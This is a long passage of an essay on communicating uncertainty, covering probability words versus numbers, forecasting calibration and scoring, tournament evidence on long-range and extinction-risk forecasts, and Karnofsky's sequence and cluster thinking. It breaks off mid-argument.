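Readers hardly distinguish "almost certain" from "very likely". They also take "unlikely" to mean about half the lowest figure the scale allows for it. If an analyst follows the rules and writes "unlikely" for a 40% chance of war, many readers will think the chance is nearer 16%.

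The averages also hide how much individual readers disagree. Good Judgment, a forecasting company that the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, asks workshop participants to put a number on a vague phrase. Their answers to one question ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%.

One remedy is to define probability words by how people understand them, instead of assigning ranges by decree. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built word lists this way in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, and readers understood them better than the official lists of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the US National Intelligence Council and the UK's Defence Intelligence. Writers who have a range to give can also print it next to the phrase, as in "very likely (above 90%)". In a 2014 survey covering 24 countries, David Budescu and other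 colleagues found that this brought readers closer to the climate panel's intended meaning.

Numbers don't remove all the ambiguity, because listeners still have to decide whether a number is large. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who tell the story, would expect a techno-optimist's figure to be about a thousand times lower. They suspect that experts turn vague fears into exact-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Still, people could be surprised at Khan's optimism only because she gave a number instead of calling catastrophe "unlikely".

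### A hostage rescue with and without numbers

The 2017 study by Friedman and colleagues is the most direct test of whether numbers suggest unearned rigor. They reasoned that if numbers make evidence look stronger than it is, decision-makers who see numbers should behave differently. They might support risky actions more readily, react more strongly to both good and bad odds, or see less need to wait for more information.

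In the first experiment, participants read about three fictional military proposals: a drone strike, help for local forces fighting an insurgency, and a plan to rescue three American aid workers held hostage, from a compound in Syria. For the rescue, some read that the hostages were "likely" to be in the compound, and others read that the chance was 65%. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how strongly they supported acting and how strongly they supported waiting for more information. The participants were 208 national security officials on a military education programme, most of them officers, and 1,458 people recruited online. Another 199 officials rated only one version of the rescue.

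None of the three predictions came true. Online participants who saw numbers supported the proposals 0.45 points less on average. In the group of 199 officials, support for the rescue was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The larger group of officials showed no clear overall difference, so the evidence for an effect on professionals comes mostly from one story about one raid. Participants who saw numbers felt slightly more confident in their ability to weigh the odds, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

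Friedman and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out why numbers made people more cautious. The table above suggests one possible reason: people who read the words may have thought they were looking at a better plan. The researchers replaced each phrase with the middle of its range on the official scale, to the nearest 5%, so "likely" became 65%, "very likely" 80% and "unlikely" 35%. In the version of the rescue that the 199 officials read, the hostages were "likely" to be in the compound, and if they were, special forces were "very likely" to get them out alive. The chance of success is 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%, with the official figures, and 0.69 × 0.85, or 59%, with the average readings of the words. The raid was also "unlikely" to kill or wound civilians, which is a 35% chance on the official scale and 16% to an average reader.

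This may not be the full explanation, because the participants could see a diagram showing the words in order on the scale. If it is right, though, the experiment shows less about rigor than it seems to and more about how words mislead.

The scenario also told readers that the analysts' judgements were subjective and their information incomplete, which is roughly what Alexander asked speakers to say. So the experiment is fairly good evidence that officials can hear an openly subjective 65% without treating it as a measurement, but it doesn't show what happens without that warning. It also compared words with round numbers, not 65% with 64.7%, and nobody in the scenario had a rival estimate or a reason to exaggerate.

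### When the speaker believes the number

A number also affects the person who states it. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked 35 questions about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014 or whether, within six months, Bashar al-Assad would be killed or no longer living in Syria. Participants answered either with a percentage or with one of the seven phrases. For a fair comparison, the researchers converted every estimate to the average percentage for the matching phrase. They then graded the converted estimates with the Brier score, the squared distance between the estimate and the truth.

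Those who used numbers did worse, by 14% among the officials and 11% among people online. Their estimates were also more extreme. The officials' estimates were on average 26 points away from 50% when they used numbers, and 19 points away when they used words. Extreme estimates worsen your score if you don't know as much as you think. If you say 95% about statements that are true 80% of the time, your average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95², or about 0.18. If you had said 80%, it would have been 0.16.

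One possible reason is that speakers anchor themselves. Someone who is nearly sure may start from 100% and come down to 95% or 90%, while someone choosing a phrase may pick "very likely", which covers much lower probabilities. But the gap shrank to 6% among officials when the researchers assigned each phrase its average numerical reading from the 1990 review. The researchers also acknowledge that some people who chose words were better calibrated by accident, because they didn't realise how wide the official range for "almost certain" was and saved the phrase for cases where they were very sure.

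The gap between numbers and words was largest among the least accurate participants, and the more accurate half did about equally well with both. Friedman and colleagues therefore suspected that training would help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) gives this some support. In its study of 1,894 national security officials, the officials had much the same trouble judging uncertainty as the general public, and two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Rationalists who practise calibration may therefore have less to fear from their own numbers than untrained officials do, but this doesn't settle how precise those numbers should be.

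### Anchors inside the community

Michael Aird, who worked for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues in *Potential downsides of using explicit probabilities* that stating a number can cause overconfidence, undervaluing of new information and anchoring. The experiments with officials give mixed results on the first two. People who *read* numbers were at least as keen to learn more as people who did not, but people who *wrote* them became overconfident. Aird dealt with anchoring in practice by collecting other people's guesses.

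Aird (2020), in *Database of existential risk estimates*, noted that most of his readers probably knew one figure for the risk of human extinction. It was a 19% chance of extinction before 2100, the median answer in an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford. According to a later review by other researchers, only 13 people took part, and none had their calibration checked first. Yet the figure appeared again and again, and Aird thought it had influenced his own choice of career. He expected Ord's new estimate, a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century, to take over the same role for another dozen years. Ord had warned readers that his numbers were meant to show only the right order of magnitude.

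Aird worried that people would anchor on a small number of estimates and get caught in an information cascade. Suppose one researcher guesses 10%. A second would have guessed 2% but sees the first figure and says 8%. A third sees both and says 9%. A newcomer who finds three researchers between 8% and 10% will think the question is nearly settled, although only the first guess was independent.

His solution was a public spreadsheet of every estimate he could find. He hoped that the anchoring effects of many different numbers would partly cancel out, and that large disagreements would make people trust any single figure less. He also offered a blank version and linked to it first, so that readers could write down their own estimates before looking at anyone else's. The blank version seems the better protection, because readers can't anchor on numbers they haven't seen.

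Collecting anchors works only if the anchors differ for good reasons. Aird admits that people who estimate these risks tend to be worried about them already, so the numbers may all be too high, and averaging them wouldn't correct that. Aird also warns in the spreadsheet that the estimates are unlikely to be very independent, since many of the estimators had probably seen each other's figures or talked at length.

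The entries still disagree widely. Estimates for AI in a copy from May 2020 run from 0.05% to 50%, though they don't all measure the same thing. The lowest is from James Fodor, who was replying directly to Ord's figure of about 10%, so he had seen the anchor and moved a long way from it. He isn't a typical reader, though, because he had set out to show how much he disagreed.

The spreadsheet also separates estimates from their caveats. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed that a failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%. He said that he had made the number up and would give different numbers if asked again. Aird copied these remarks into a column of notes, but the estimate column has only "~10%", so sorting or averaging that column drops the remarks. The same copy gives the average of eight estimates of total risk, rescaled to a century, as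 18.20%, though nobody whose guess went into it claimed to know the risk to a hundredth of a percentage point. One of the eight is the astronomer Martin Rees's remark that civilisation's odds of lasting the century are "no better than fifty-fifty".

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar problem in forecasting tournaments. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of extinction from AI and other causes. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to score these forecasts, and a correct forecast of extinction could never be rewarded. So they rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. The idea is that if you can't tell what others will say, your best guess is your own careful estimate, since they'll be working from the same evidence.

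Publishing the results weakens that reasoning. Suppose the last tournament's median was 3% and you think the risk is 10%. You know the other forecasters have read the report and know that you have too, so you can expect many of them to say something near 3%. You'll probably earn more by saying 4% than 10%, even if no one has changed their mind about the risk. Game theorists call the 3% a focal point, an answer people can converge on because everyone knows it, whether or not it's accurate.

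Narayanan and Kapoor say only that this could happen in future tournaments. Reciprocal scoring has worked well on questions about the effects of COVID-19 policies, where researchers could compare it with ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI catastrophe is different because little new evidence arrives that would move forecasters away from the old median. If the estimates in the next tournament are closer together, it will be hard to tell whether the forecasters have learned something or have only read the same report.

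## What forecasting records say about precise guesses

A probability can contain information even if it misleads the people who hear it. Suppose you rate some events at 70% and others at 80%. Replacing both figures with "likely" loses information if the events you rate at 80% happen more often, but not if both groups happen equally often. Forecasting tournaments let researchers check this, though mostly for events a few months away.

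### Scoring a forecast

Checking forecasts requires a scoring rule. Suppose you give a 60% chance that a government will fall this year. Your Brier score is 0.4² = 0.16 if it falls and 0.6² = 0.36 if it survives, and lower is better. Your logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability you gave to what happened, so it is ln 0.6 = −0.51 if the government falls and ln 0.4 = −0.92 if it survives, and closer to zero is better.

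As with the Brier score, you get the best expected log score by reporting the probability you believe. If you believe 60% but announce 80% to sound bolder, your expected score worsens from −0.67 to −0.78.

The Brier score and the log score differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong. The Brier scores for failed forecasts of 99% and 99.99% barely differ, at 0.98 and almost exactly 1. The log scores are −4.6 and −9.2. If you forecast 100% and the event doesn't happen, your log score is minus infinity, and your average stays there however well you forecast afterward.

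### What rounding costs

The largest test of precise guesses uses data from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The volunteers answered questions about world affairs, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) analysed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 of these questions.

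Everyone in the tournament answered with a percentage. The researchers sorted the percentages into a few categories, replaced each percentage with the midpoint of its category, and scored the forecasts again. With three categories, which match "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, a forecast of 72% becomes 83.3%. With two, which match an analyst writing only "we judge that", it becomes 75%. To represent a list of seven probability words, they tried both seven equal categories and the official 2015 American scale, which has narrow categories at the two ends and wide ones for "likely" and "unlikely".

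This table gives the average increase in the Brier score after rounding:

| Forecasters | Seven words, 2015 scale | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |
| Everyone | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |

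Even untrained people's guesses contained much more information than "probably" or "probably not". But rounding guesses to seven well-chosen categories worsened the average forecaster's score by less than 1%, so using all hundred percentage points helped only a little. Rounding hurt the scores of the superforecasters, whom the project picked each year from its top 2%, far more.

The largest percentage losses from rounding look worse than they are, because superforecasters' Brier scores were often already close to zero. A forecast of 1% for something that doesn't happen scores 0.0001. Rounding it to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, which is 625 times as high, although both forecasts correctly put the event below 50%. On the median question, rounding to seven equal categories made superforecasters' scores 10% worse, and rounding to two made them 142% worse.

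Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many probability categories each person could use before further detail stopped making a measurable difference to accuracy. Superforecasters averaged 11.3, which means steps of about nine percentage points. The regression implies fewer than four for a typical man outside that group. These figures depend partly on sample size, since a small loss of accuracy is hard to detect in someone who made few forecasts. Still, they don't support distinguishing 12% from 13%. The forecasters seldom drew such distinctions anyway, since 49% of their forecasts were multiples of ten and another 25% were other multiples of five.

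The results at the extremes matter most for guesses about disasters. Rounding hurt superforecasters' accuracy in every part of the scale. But for forecasters as a whole, replacing forecasts below about 15% with roughly 7%, and those above about 85% with roughly 93%, improved log scores by 1.1% on average and 7.5% at the median. Many people had given 0% or 1% to events that happened more often than that, so an ordinary person's "1%" deserves less trust than the same person's "30%".

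Skill with fine distinctions seems to be learnable. Education, numeracy and tests of thinking style predicted almost none of it once the researchers controlled for general accuracy. People randomly assigned to an hour of training could use about 0.65 more probability categories than people without it, and working in a team added about half a category.

A forecaster's percentages can contain information even if asking for percentages makes some people overconfident. The rounding study is therefore compatible with the experiment in which officials who answered in percentages did worse than officials who chose phrases. That experiment varied how people answered, while the rounding study only discarded detail from answers already given as numbers. The rounding study's results also depend on readers taking each phrase to mean the midpoint of its category. Real readers don't, so using words probably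 loses more information in practice than the table suggests.

### One blogger's record

Tournament forecasters practise on questions that others choose, but Alexander has published his own list of predictions nearly every year since 2014 and graded it afterwards. In 2021 he gave a 70% chance that the Tokyo Olympics would happen on schedule and a 60% chance that he would be engaged by the end of the year. He restates low probabilities as high ones, so a 10% prediction counts as a 90% prediction of the opposite.

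The table gives the share that came true in three of those years. The figures for 2016 come from a reader's comment on the economics site Econlib (2017), and the others come from Astral Codex Ten's *2020 Predictions* and *Grading My 2021 Predictions*.

| Stated probability | 2016 | 2020 | 2021 | Three years together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 of 13 | 2 of 9 | 7 of 13 | 49% |
| 60% | 12 of 21 | 8 of 16 | 11 of 22 | 53% |
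| 70% | 13 of 16 | 15 of 21 | 20 of 26 | 76% |
| 80% | 13 of 16 | 14 of 22 | 20 of 23 | 77% |
| 90% | 16 of 17 | 16 of 19 | 10 of 11 | 89% |

His guesses clearly contain information, since the things he called 90% happened far more often than the things he called 60%. But his 70% and 80% predictions came true equally often, and his 60% predictions came true barely more than half the time. This may be bad luck, because chance alone typically shifts the share that comes true by five or six points when a row of the table has about 60 predictions. He would need around 150 predictions at each level to show reliably that his 80% predictions come true more often than his 70% ones.

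You can ignore the row for 50%, because Alexander could have turned a miss into a hit by writing "Trump is not re-elected" instead of "Trump is re-elected", without changing his opinion.

In 2020 Alexander was overconfident in almost every row. He traced most of the mistakes to expecting lockdowns to end much sooner and not foreseeing his dispute with the New York Times. A hundred predictions that share two assumptions are much weaker evidence about calibration than a hundred unrelated ones. Alexander wondered whether a forecaster who is well calibrated overall should expect to look slightly underconfident in normal years and very overconfident in the few strange ones. He had been about 4% underconfident in 2019 and 10% overconfident in 2020. He may be right, but testing the idea would take several more strange years.

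Choosing your own questions also makes calibration easier, because you can fill the list with things you know well. Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, writes in *Evaluating 2021 ACX Predictions* that calibration is only a small part of predicting well. A LessWrong user compared the 2021 forecasts and found that Mowshowitz beat Alexander and prediction markets beat both. However, Mowshowitz had seen Alexander's numbers first, and market traders could have read both lists.

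### Looking further ahead

The average forecast in the rounding study came 76 days before its question closed. Precision improved accuracy at every time range the researchers could test, but none of their questions ran for many years. Alexander made five-year predictions in 2018. In Astral Codex Ten's *Grading My 2018 Predictions For 2023* (2023), he says they felt "fifty times harder" than one-year predictions, not five times, and that he had partly given up on probabilities and made "total guesses" instead.

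Comparing short-range questions with long-range ones on a forecasting site may not show how much accuracy declines with time, because people may ask easier questions about the distant future, such as whether some unlikely thing will happen by 2040. The pseudonymous writer niplav made this comparison with data from Metaculus and PredictionBook, a site where people record their own predictions, and found correlations between accuracy and time range very close to zero. Forecasts on long-range questions were even slightly more accurate, but if those questions were easier, this doesn't mean that anyone can forecast well that far ahead.

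The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is a better test because experts and superforecasters answered the same questions. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

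The forecasters did especially badly on AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, for log scores of −3.8 and −2.5. Across that question and three other measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Four questions about one fast-moving technology provide little more evidence than one would, so these results don't overturn the superforecasters' record. But AI is the subject on which people most want to rely on that record.

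Known results also let people correct later forecasts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives experts' median forecasts of political events alongside a version adjusted for the experts' pessimism. Such an adjustment requires earlier forecasts to compare with what happened.

### Two forecasters and a 1% floor

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that a forecaster's record can't reveal a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true chance of every event they forecast, with those chances spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true chance. G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true chance is lower, even if it is one in a million.

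Narayanan and Kapoor compare two forecasters who forecast different sets of events, and F is the better of the two. They estimate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the log score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to have a 95% chance that F gets the better score. They conclude that systematic overestimation of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

You can check the log-score figure. Call G's floor ε, so ε = 0.01. For an event with a true chance p below ε, F's expected advantage is:

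p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) ≈ p ln(p/ε) + ε − p

Above ε there is no advantage, because F and G say the same thing. Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1, the advantage is ε²/4, or 0.000025 per forecast. Luck matters far more. With true chances spread evenly, the variance of a single log score is 0.25, so over N forecasts each, the difference between two average scores has a standard deviation of √(0.5/N). For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, F's advantage has to be 1.645 standard deviations:

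ε²/4 = 1.645 × √(0.5/N), so N ≈ 2.2 billion

This is about twenty times Narayanan and Kapoor's figure, because their footnote leaves out the constant factors. The same calculation for the Brier score gives about 1.9 trillion, close to what they say.

So the arithmetic, if anything, overstates how much forecasting records can show. But nearly all the luck comes from giving F and G different events, since one of them may draw harder questions. Tournaments usually ask everyone the same questions, in which case F and G get identical scores whenever the true chance is above 1%, and those questions add no noise.

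When the true chance p is below 1% and the event doesn't happen, F gains about ε − p on G, which is never more than 0.01. If it does happen, F loses ln(ε/p). The average gain over all questions is still ε²/4. The average squared difference also comes to about ε²/4, nearly all of it from the few events that happen, so the standard deviation is now only ε/2 per question. Over N questions:

N × ε²/4 = 1.645 × √N × ε/2
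√N = 3.29/ε = 329
N ≈ 108,000

Only 1% of these questions have a true chance below 1%, and the rest don't help distinguish F from G. If you ask only about events with true chances spread evenly below 1%, you need about 1,400 questions. The bell-curve approximation gives about 1,080, but with that many questions only around five of the events would happen, which is too few for the approximation to be accurate.

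| Score | Different events | Same events | Same events, all with a chance below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 2.2 billion | 108,000 | 1,080 |
| Brier | 1.9 trillion | 81,000 | 810 |

A thousand questions is a lot, but one tournament could ask that many, and larger exaggerations take fewer questions to detect. Suppose G says 1% about hundreds of unrelated events whose true chances are all one in a million. Almost certainly, none of the first 300 will happen. If the 1% were right, the chance of that would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A few hundred suitable questions therefore make it easy to catch someone who exaggerates risks by a factor of ten thousand.

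Confirming a tiny probability is much harder than refuting one that is too high. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that a contest with n questions can't test calibration for probabilities below about 5/n. By that rule, checking F's "one in a million" would take about five million questions, and the 380 questions in the rounding study can't test probabilities below about 1.3%. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman said that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, but by the same rule "very rare" can't mean one in a thousand.

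*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) argues that ordinary scoring rules aren't enough to evaluate forecasts of extreme events, and proposes separate checks on whether a forecaster gives extreme outcomes too much or too little probability. Those checks still require some extreme outcomes to have happened.

### The high end of a range, or the mean

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that log scoring encourages forecasters to exaggerate. The penalty for giving 0% to something that happens is infinite, so they say that a forecaster with only a range of estimates should rationally report the higher end. But in a footnote to the same essay, they say that the forecaster does best by reporting the mean of the range.

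The footnote is right. If you're 90% sure that the chance of some disaster is 0.01% and 10% sure that it's 5%, the mean is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.5%.

| What you report | Expected log score |
|---|---|
| 0.01%, the figure you think most likely | −0.047 |
| 0.5%, the mean | −0.032 |
| 5%, the high end | −0.066 |

The high end does worst of the three. The Brier score also favours the mean, so the infinite penalty doesn't explain the mean's advantage. The mean is also the right figure for a bet or an expected-value calculation, so it is odd to call it an exaggeration.

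Their worry still has some merit. When a range is lopsided, the mean can be far above the median, and here it is fifty times higher. According to the footnote, the median may be closer to what people ordinarily mean by a "true belief". Almost all of the 0.5% also comes from your guess that the gloomier estimate has a 10% chance of being right. If you cut that to 2%, your report falls to about 0.1%. If you faced hundreds of similar disasters, a log score would show which guess was better.

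### Whether the skill carries over

There aren't hundreds of events like human extinction on which to test forecasters. You could put together a set of other unlikely events, such as coups in stable countries, and find out who tends to overestimate the chance of rare events. That record would help you judge extinction estimates only if people are as good at estimating the chance of extinction as the chance of a coup.

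In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor return to the example of an alien landing, this time with a forecaster who has an excellent record on elections but no evidence about aliens. That record wouldn't make you believe the forecast. The example is a little unfair, because a forecaster who gave reasons would deserve more of a hearing, and some forecasting skill does transfer. Superforecasters generally kept outperforming others in later years of the Good Judgment tournament, and the level of precision that was useful in a forecast depended little on the question's region or topic. But those questions were all about world affairs and closed within months.

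The 2022 tournament gives the most direct evidence so far. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, and all the correlations were close to zero. The more accurate forecasters didn't tend to give higher or lower estimates, so for now the results give no reason to side with the pessimists or the optimists. Short-range skill could still be useful for long-range questions, since 38 questions are too few to rank individuals well.

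Asking people about a tiny risk may also change how likely they think it is. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post from the same institute, says that people mostly treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them far too much weight when asked to think about them. This may inflate extinction estimates, since everyone who gives one has been asked to think about extinction.

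The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The institute plans to use the results to see whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction.

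## Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Forecasting records can't yet show whether guesses about extinction or the far future are any good. People still have to decide how much to rely on them, for example when one makes a donation look thousands of times better than the alternatives. Karnofsky wrote about this in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), a long GiveWell post explaining how the charity evaluator reasons. GiveWell compared very different projects, such as mosquito nets in Africa and research into climate change, by rating each on several criteria and limiting the influence of any one criterion. Some readers found this odd, since in theory a strong enough score on the most important one should make up for everything else.

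Karnofsky's explanation is that people make decisions in two styles. In sequence thinking, you break a decision into key questions, make your best guess on each, and accept whatever conclusion follows. In cluster thinking, you look at the decision from several separate perspectives, draw a conclusion from each, and weigh the conclusions, limiting how much the uncertain ones can count. A perspective can be a detailed calculation or something as crude as "plans like this usually go badly".

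Both styles can use expected values, but they differ in how far an uncertain line of reasoning can move the decision. For a cluster thinker, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty counts no more than an equally shaky argument that it's ten times as promising. Karnofsky calls an argument robust if its conclusion probably wouldn't change with more information and thought, which is resilience applied to a whole argument.

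### Vaccines or space colonies

Karnofsky imagines choosing between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus and one that does basic research to improve the odds that people eventually colonise space. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each charity saves per dollar. For the research charity, this is the improvement in the odds of colonisation, multiplied by the value of colonisation in lives, divided by the charity's budget. The sequence thinker in the example isn't naive about these estimates and discounts both of them:

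| Reason for the discount | Vaccination | Space research |
|---|---|---|
| Costs may be too low and evidence too rosy | 50% | |
| The calculation is very speculative | | 95% |
| The organisation may be badly run | 50% | 75% |
| Experts seem to prefer vaccination | | 80% |
| Charities like the vaccination one have a better record | | 95% |
| Share of the raw estimate that remains | 25% | 0.0125% |

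Space research therefore still comes out ahead if its raw estimate is more than 2,000 times higher, which is easy to reach when the calculation includes the value of settling the galaxy. Suppose, with invented figures, that before the discounts vaccination saves one life per $1,000, while the research charity spends $1 million a year and raises the odds of colonisation by one in a billion. If colonisation is worth 10¹⁵ lives, research costs $8,000 per life after the discounts and vaccination costs $4,000. If colonisation is worth 10¹⁶ lives, research costs $800 per life, so the donor's choice depends on the value of colonisation, which is the number the donor knows least about.

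The discounts don't help much, because they are guesses too. Hardly anyone could explain why a discount should be 95% instead of 99%, yet changing both 95% discounts to 99% would raise the bar from 2,000 to 50,000.

The cluster thinker considers the same facts. The calculation for vaccination gives an impressive result and probably isn't far wrong, which is a major point in vaccination's favour. The calculation for space research comes out ahead even after the discounts, but it's so uncertain that this is only a minor point. Vaccination also has the better organisation, expert support and the better track record, and the cluster thinker is fairly confident of all three. So the cluster thinker gives the money to vaccination without forming any view on how likely or valuable colonisation is, and would still do so if someone raised the value of colonisation to 10³⁰ lives.

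The cap depends on how uncertain the argument is. Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, objected in the comments that importance should matter as well as certainty. Karnofsky agreed and said that an extremely uncertain argument can matter only a little, but a moderately certain one can matter a lot if the stakes are high, and a highly certain one can outweigh everything else. If the calculation is robust enough, both styles give the same answer.

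### One wrong link

Karnofsky's first argument for cluster thinking is that one bad guess can ruin a chain of guesses. His example comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who defended cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology will revive them. Hanson listed ten conditions that must all hold for revival and gave each a probability between 50% and 80%. The chance of revival is about 0.1% if all ten are at 50% and about 11% if they are all at 80%.

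Hanson also put a dollar value on the chance of revival. According to a passage that a reader quotes in the comments on his blog, Overcoming Bias, a 5% chance is worth $125,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. At that rate, a 0.1% chance is worth about $2,400 and an 11% chance about $270,000. But if the true probability of just one condition is 0.00001, the chance of revival is at most one in 100,000, and cryonics is worth at most $25.

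One reader accepted Hanson's ten conditions but put four of them between 0.1% and 10%, which gave a result of about 1 in 7 million, worth 34 cents. The reader mistakenly described this as about one in a billion. The reader gave 5% to the claim that freezing preserves enough of the brain only "to be deferential", which sounds like one of Karnofsky's modesty probabilities. Another reader put the chance of success at 0.02%. A different list of conditions, by the commenter jimrandomh, comes to 29%, about 2 million times the lowest answer.

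Karnofsky adds that the errors usually make plans look better than they are, because forgetting a condition leaves out a factor that could only have lowered the estimated chance of success. This is true if every condition on the list is necessary. But a chain can also be too pessimistic if someone lists one route to success and overlooks others.

The same comments include a weaker point against chains. A commenter reported a study in which people who estimated a combined event directly did better than people who estimated its components, but noted that estimating components isn't the same as estimating a series of conditions, each assuming the earlier ones hold. The list of conditions at least showed readers where they disagreed with Hanson.

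### Lessons from forecasters

Karnofsky also argues that cluster thinking resembles what good forecasters do. He quotes the election forecaster Nate Silver, who says he worries when his forecasts differ radically from his competitors'. Silver says the forecasters Tetlock calls foxes do in their heads what a group does when it pools its opinions. Karnofsky says that if one component of a forecasting program differs from the rest by a factor of ten billion, the likely cause is a bug.

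The 2022 tournament supports part of this, since the median forecast was much more accurate than individual ones. But forecasters can use results to learn which models to trust. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt noted in the comments that people who compare charities generally have no such data.

Forecasters also lose little by ignoring an outlier, because a probability can't exceed 1, whereas the value of a donation has no such limit. Robert Wiblin, an effective altruist, suggested that cluster thinking improves your typical result but may worsen your average one, because it fails when a single insight is far more important than the others. Suppose your usual project does 1 unit of good, and you hear 100 strange arguments, each claiming that a different project is 1,000 times better. One argument is right, and the other 99 projects are worthless. If you ignore all the arguments, you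 make the right choice 99 times and do 100 units of good. If you follow them all, you're wrong 99 times but do 1,000 units. If only one strange argument in 10,000 is right, though, ignoring them does ten times more good. Nobody has counted how often such arguments are right, so we can't tell from this example which style does more good.

### The drunk and the unforeseen

Karnofsky rejected Wiblin's suggestion, partly because he thinks sequence thinking can lead to plainly irrational choices. A drunk person might think of an excellent reason to jump from a height. They could discount the reason because they're drunk, but they would be choosing the discount with the same impaired mind. A fixed limit on how far an unusual argument can move them is safer. Karnofsky thinks nearly everyone needs some version of this limit even when sober, because people easily overrate their own rationality.

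The example is convincing because the drunk person knows about the impairment and has a safe alternative, staying put. A government facing a possible pandemic may have no safe alternative, since doing nothing could be the dangerous choice.

He makes a similar argument about fanatics who justify violence by a distant goal. The worse the means, he says, the more robust the case for the end must be, and a larger promised benefit can't make up for a weak case. He concedes that cluster thinkers can also be too sure of a bad ideology or go along with terrible customs.

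His next argument is that a sequence thinker can only add up the outcomes they have thought of, and Karnofsky expects most of the effects of charity to be ones he hasn't thought of. He thinks rough rules deal with these better, because experts' opinions are often a good guide to where the arguments you haven't heard would lead, and breaking common-sense morality often turns out badly in ways nobody predicted. This is plausible, but he supports it with his impressions rather than a count of cases. People also trust such rules because of consequences they noticed. If DiGiovanni is right about how little we understand the far future, the rules may be no better a guide to it than a calculation is.

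Karnofsky admits that his last argument will convince the fewest people. He thinks sequence thinkers settle too quickly on a favourite cause and stop learning. Their models lead them to focus on the one or two numbers that most affect the result, such as the value of space colonisation, and these are often the hardest to learn about. A cluster thinker sees a close decision with several uncertainties, some of which a few months of research could reduce.

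### Regression to normality

Cluster thinkers often add a rule that Karnofsky calls regression to normality, which requires a more robust argument for a stranger action. You can think of this as including "what seems normal is good" among the perspectives. He compares it to the stock market, where an amateur who thinks a share is underpriced should give that opinion no weight, however good the reasoning seems, because better-informed people have already set the price. Someone who knows a subject well can disagree with the consensus more often.

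The comparison works best where people bear the consequences of their mistakes. A trader who misjudges a share loses money, but people who are wrong about how much animals suffer lose nothing, so there's less reason to expect the normal view to be accurate. Karnofsky thinks effective altruists regress to normality too little and most other people do it far too much.

### A formula for shaky models

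In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), Karnofsky tried to express the idea mathematically. He compares two bets. One pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. The other pays $100 if a business you know little about goes public. Your best guess is that this has a 60% chance, but you lower it to 50% to be cautious. Both bets have an expected value of $50, but he thinks the second bet's expected value should count for less in your decision.

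His method treats each way of evaluating an action as a separate model. Model i gives the action an expected value eᵢ. If you improved the model by adding what it leaves out, the value would change, and uᵢ is the standard deviation of where it might end up. If these uncertainties follow bell curves and the models' errors are unrelated, the combined estimate is:

(e₁/u₁² + e₂/u₂² + …) / (1/u₁² + 1/u₂² + …)

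Karnofsky imagines an investor whose investments have succeeded only a third of the time. Suppose this record alone suggests an average loss of $10 on a new bet, with a standard deviation of $20 (the figures are invented). The calculation for the coin is nearly certain, so suppose its standard deviation is $1. The combined estimate is then a gain of $49.85, and the investor should take the bet. If the standard deviation for the business is $60, the combined estimate is a loss of $4, and the investor should decline.

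The formula doesn't contain a cap, though it's easy to read it as if it did. Suppose an ordinary charity is worth 1 unit, with a standard deviation of 1, and a speculative calculation gives some project 1,000 units:

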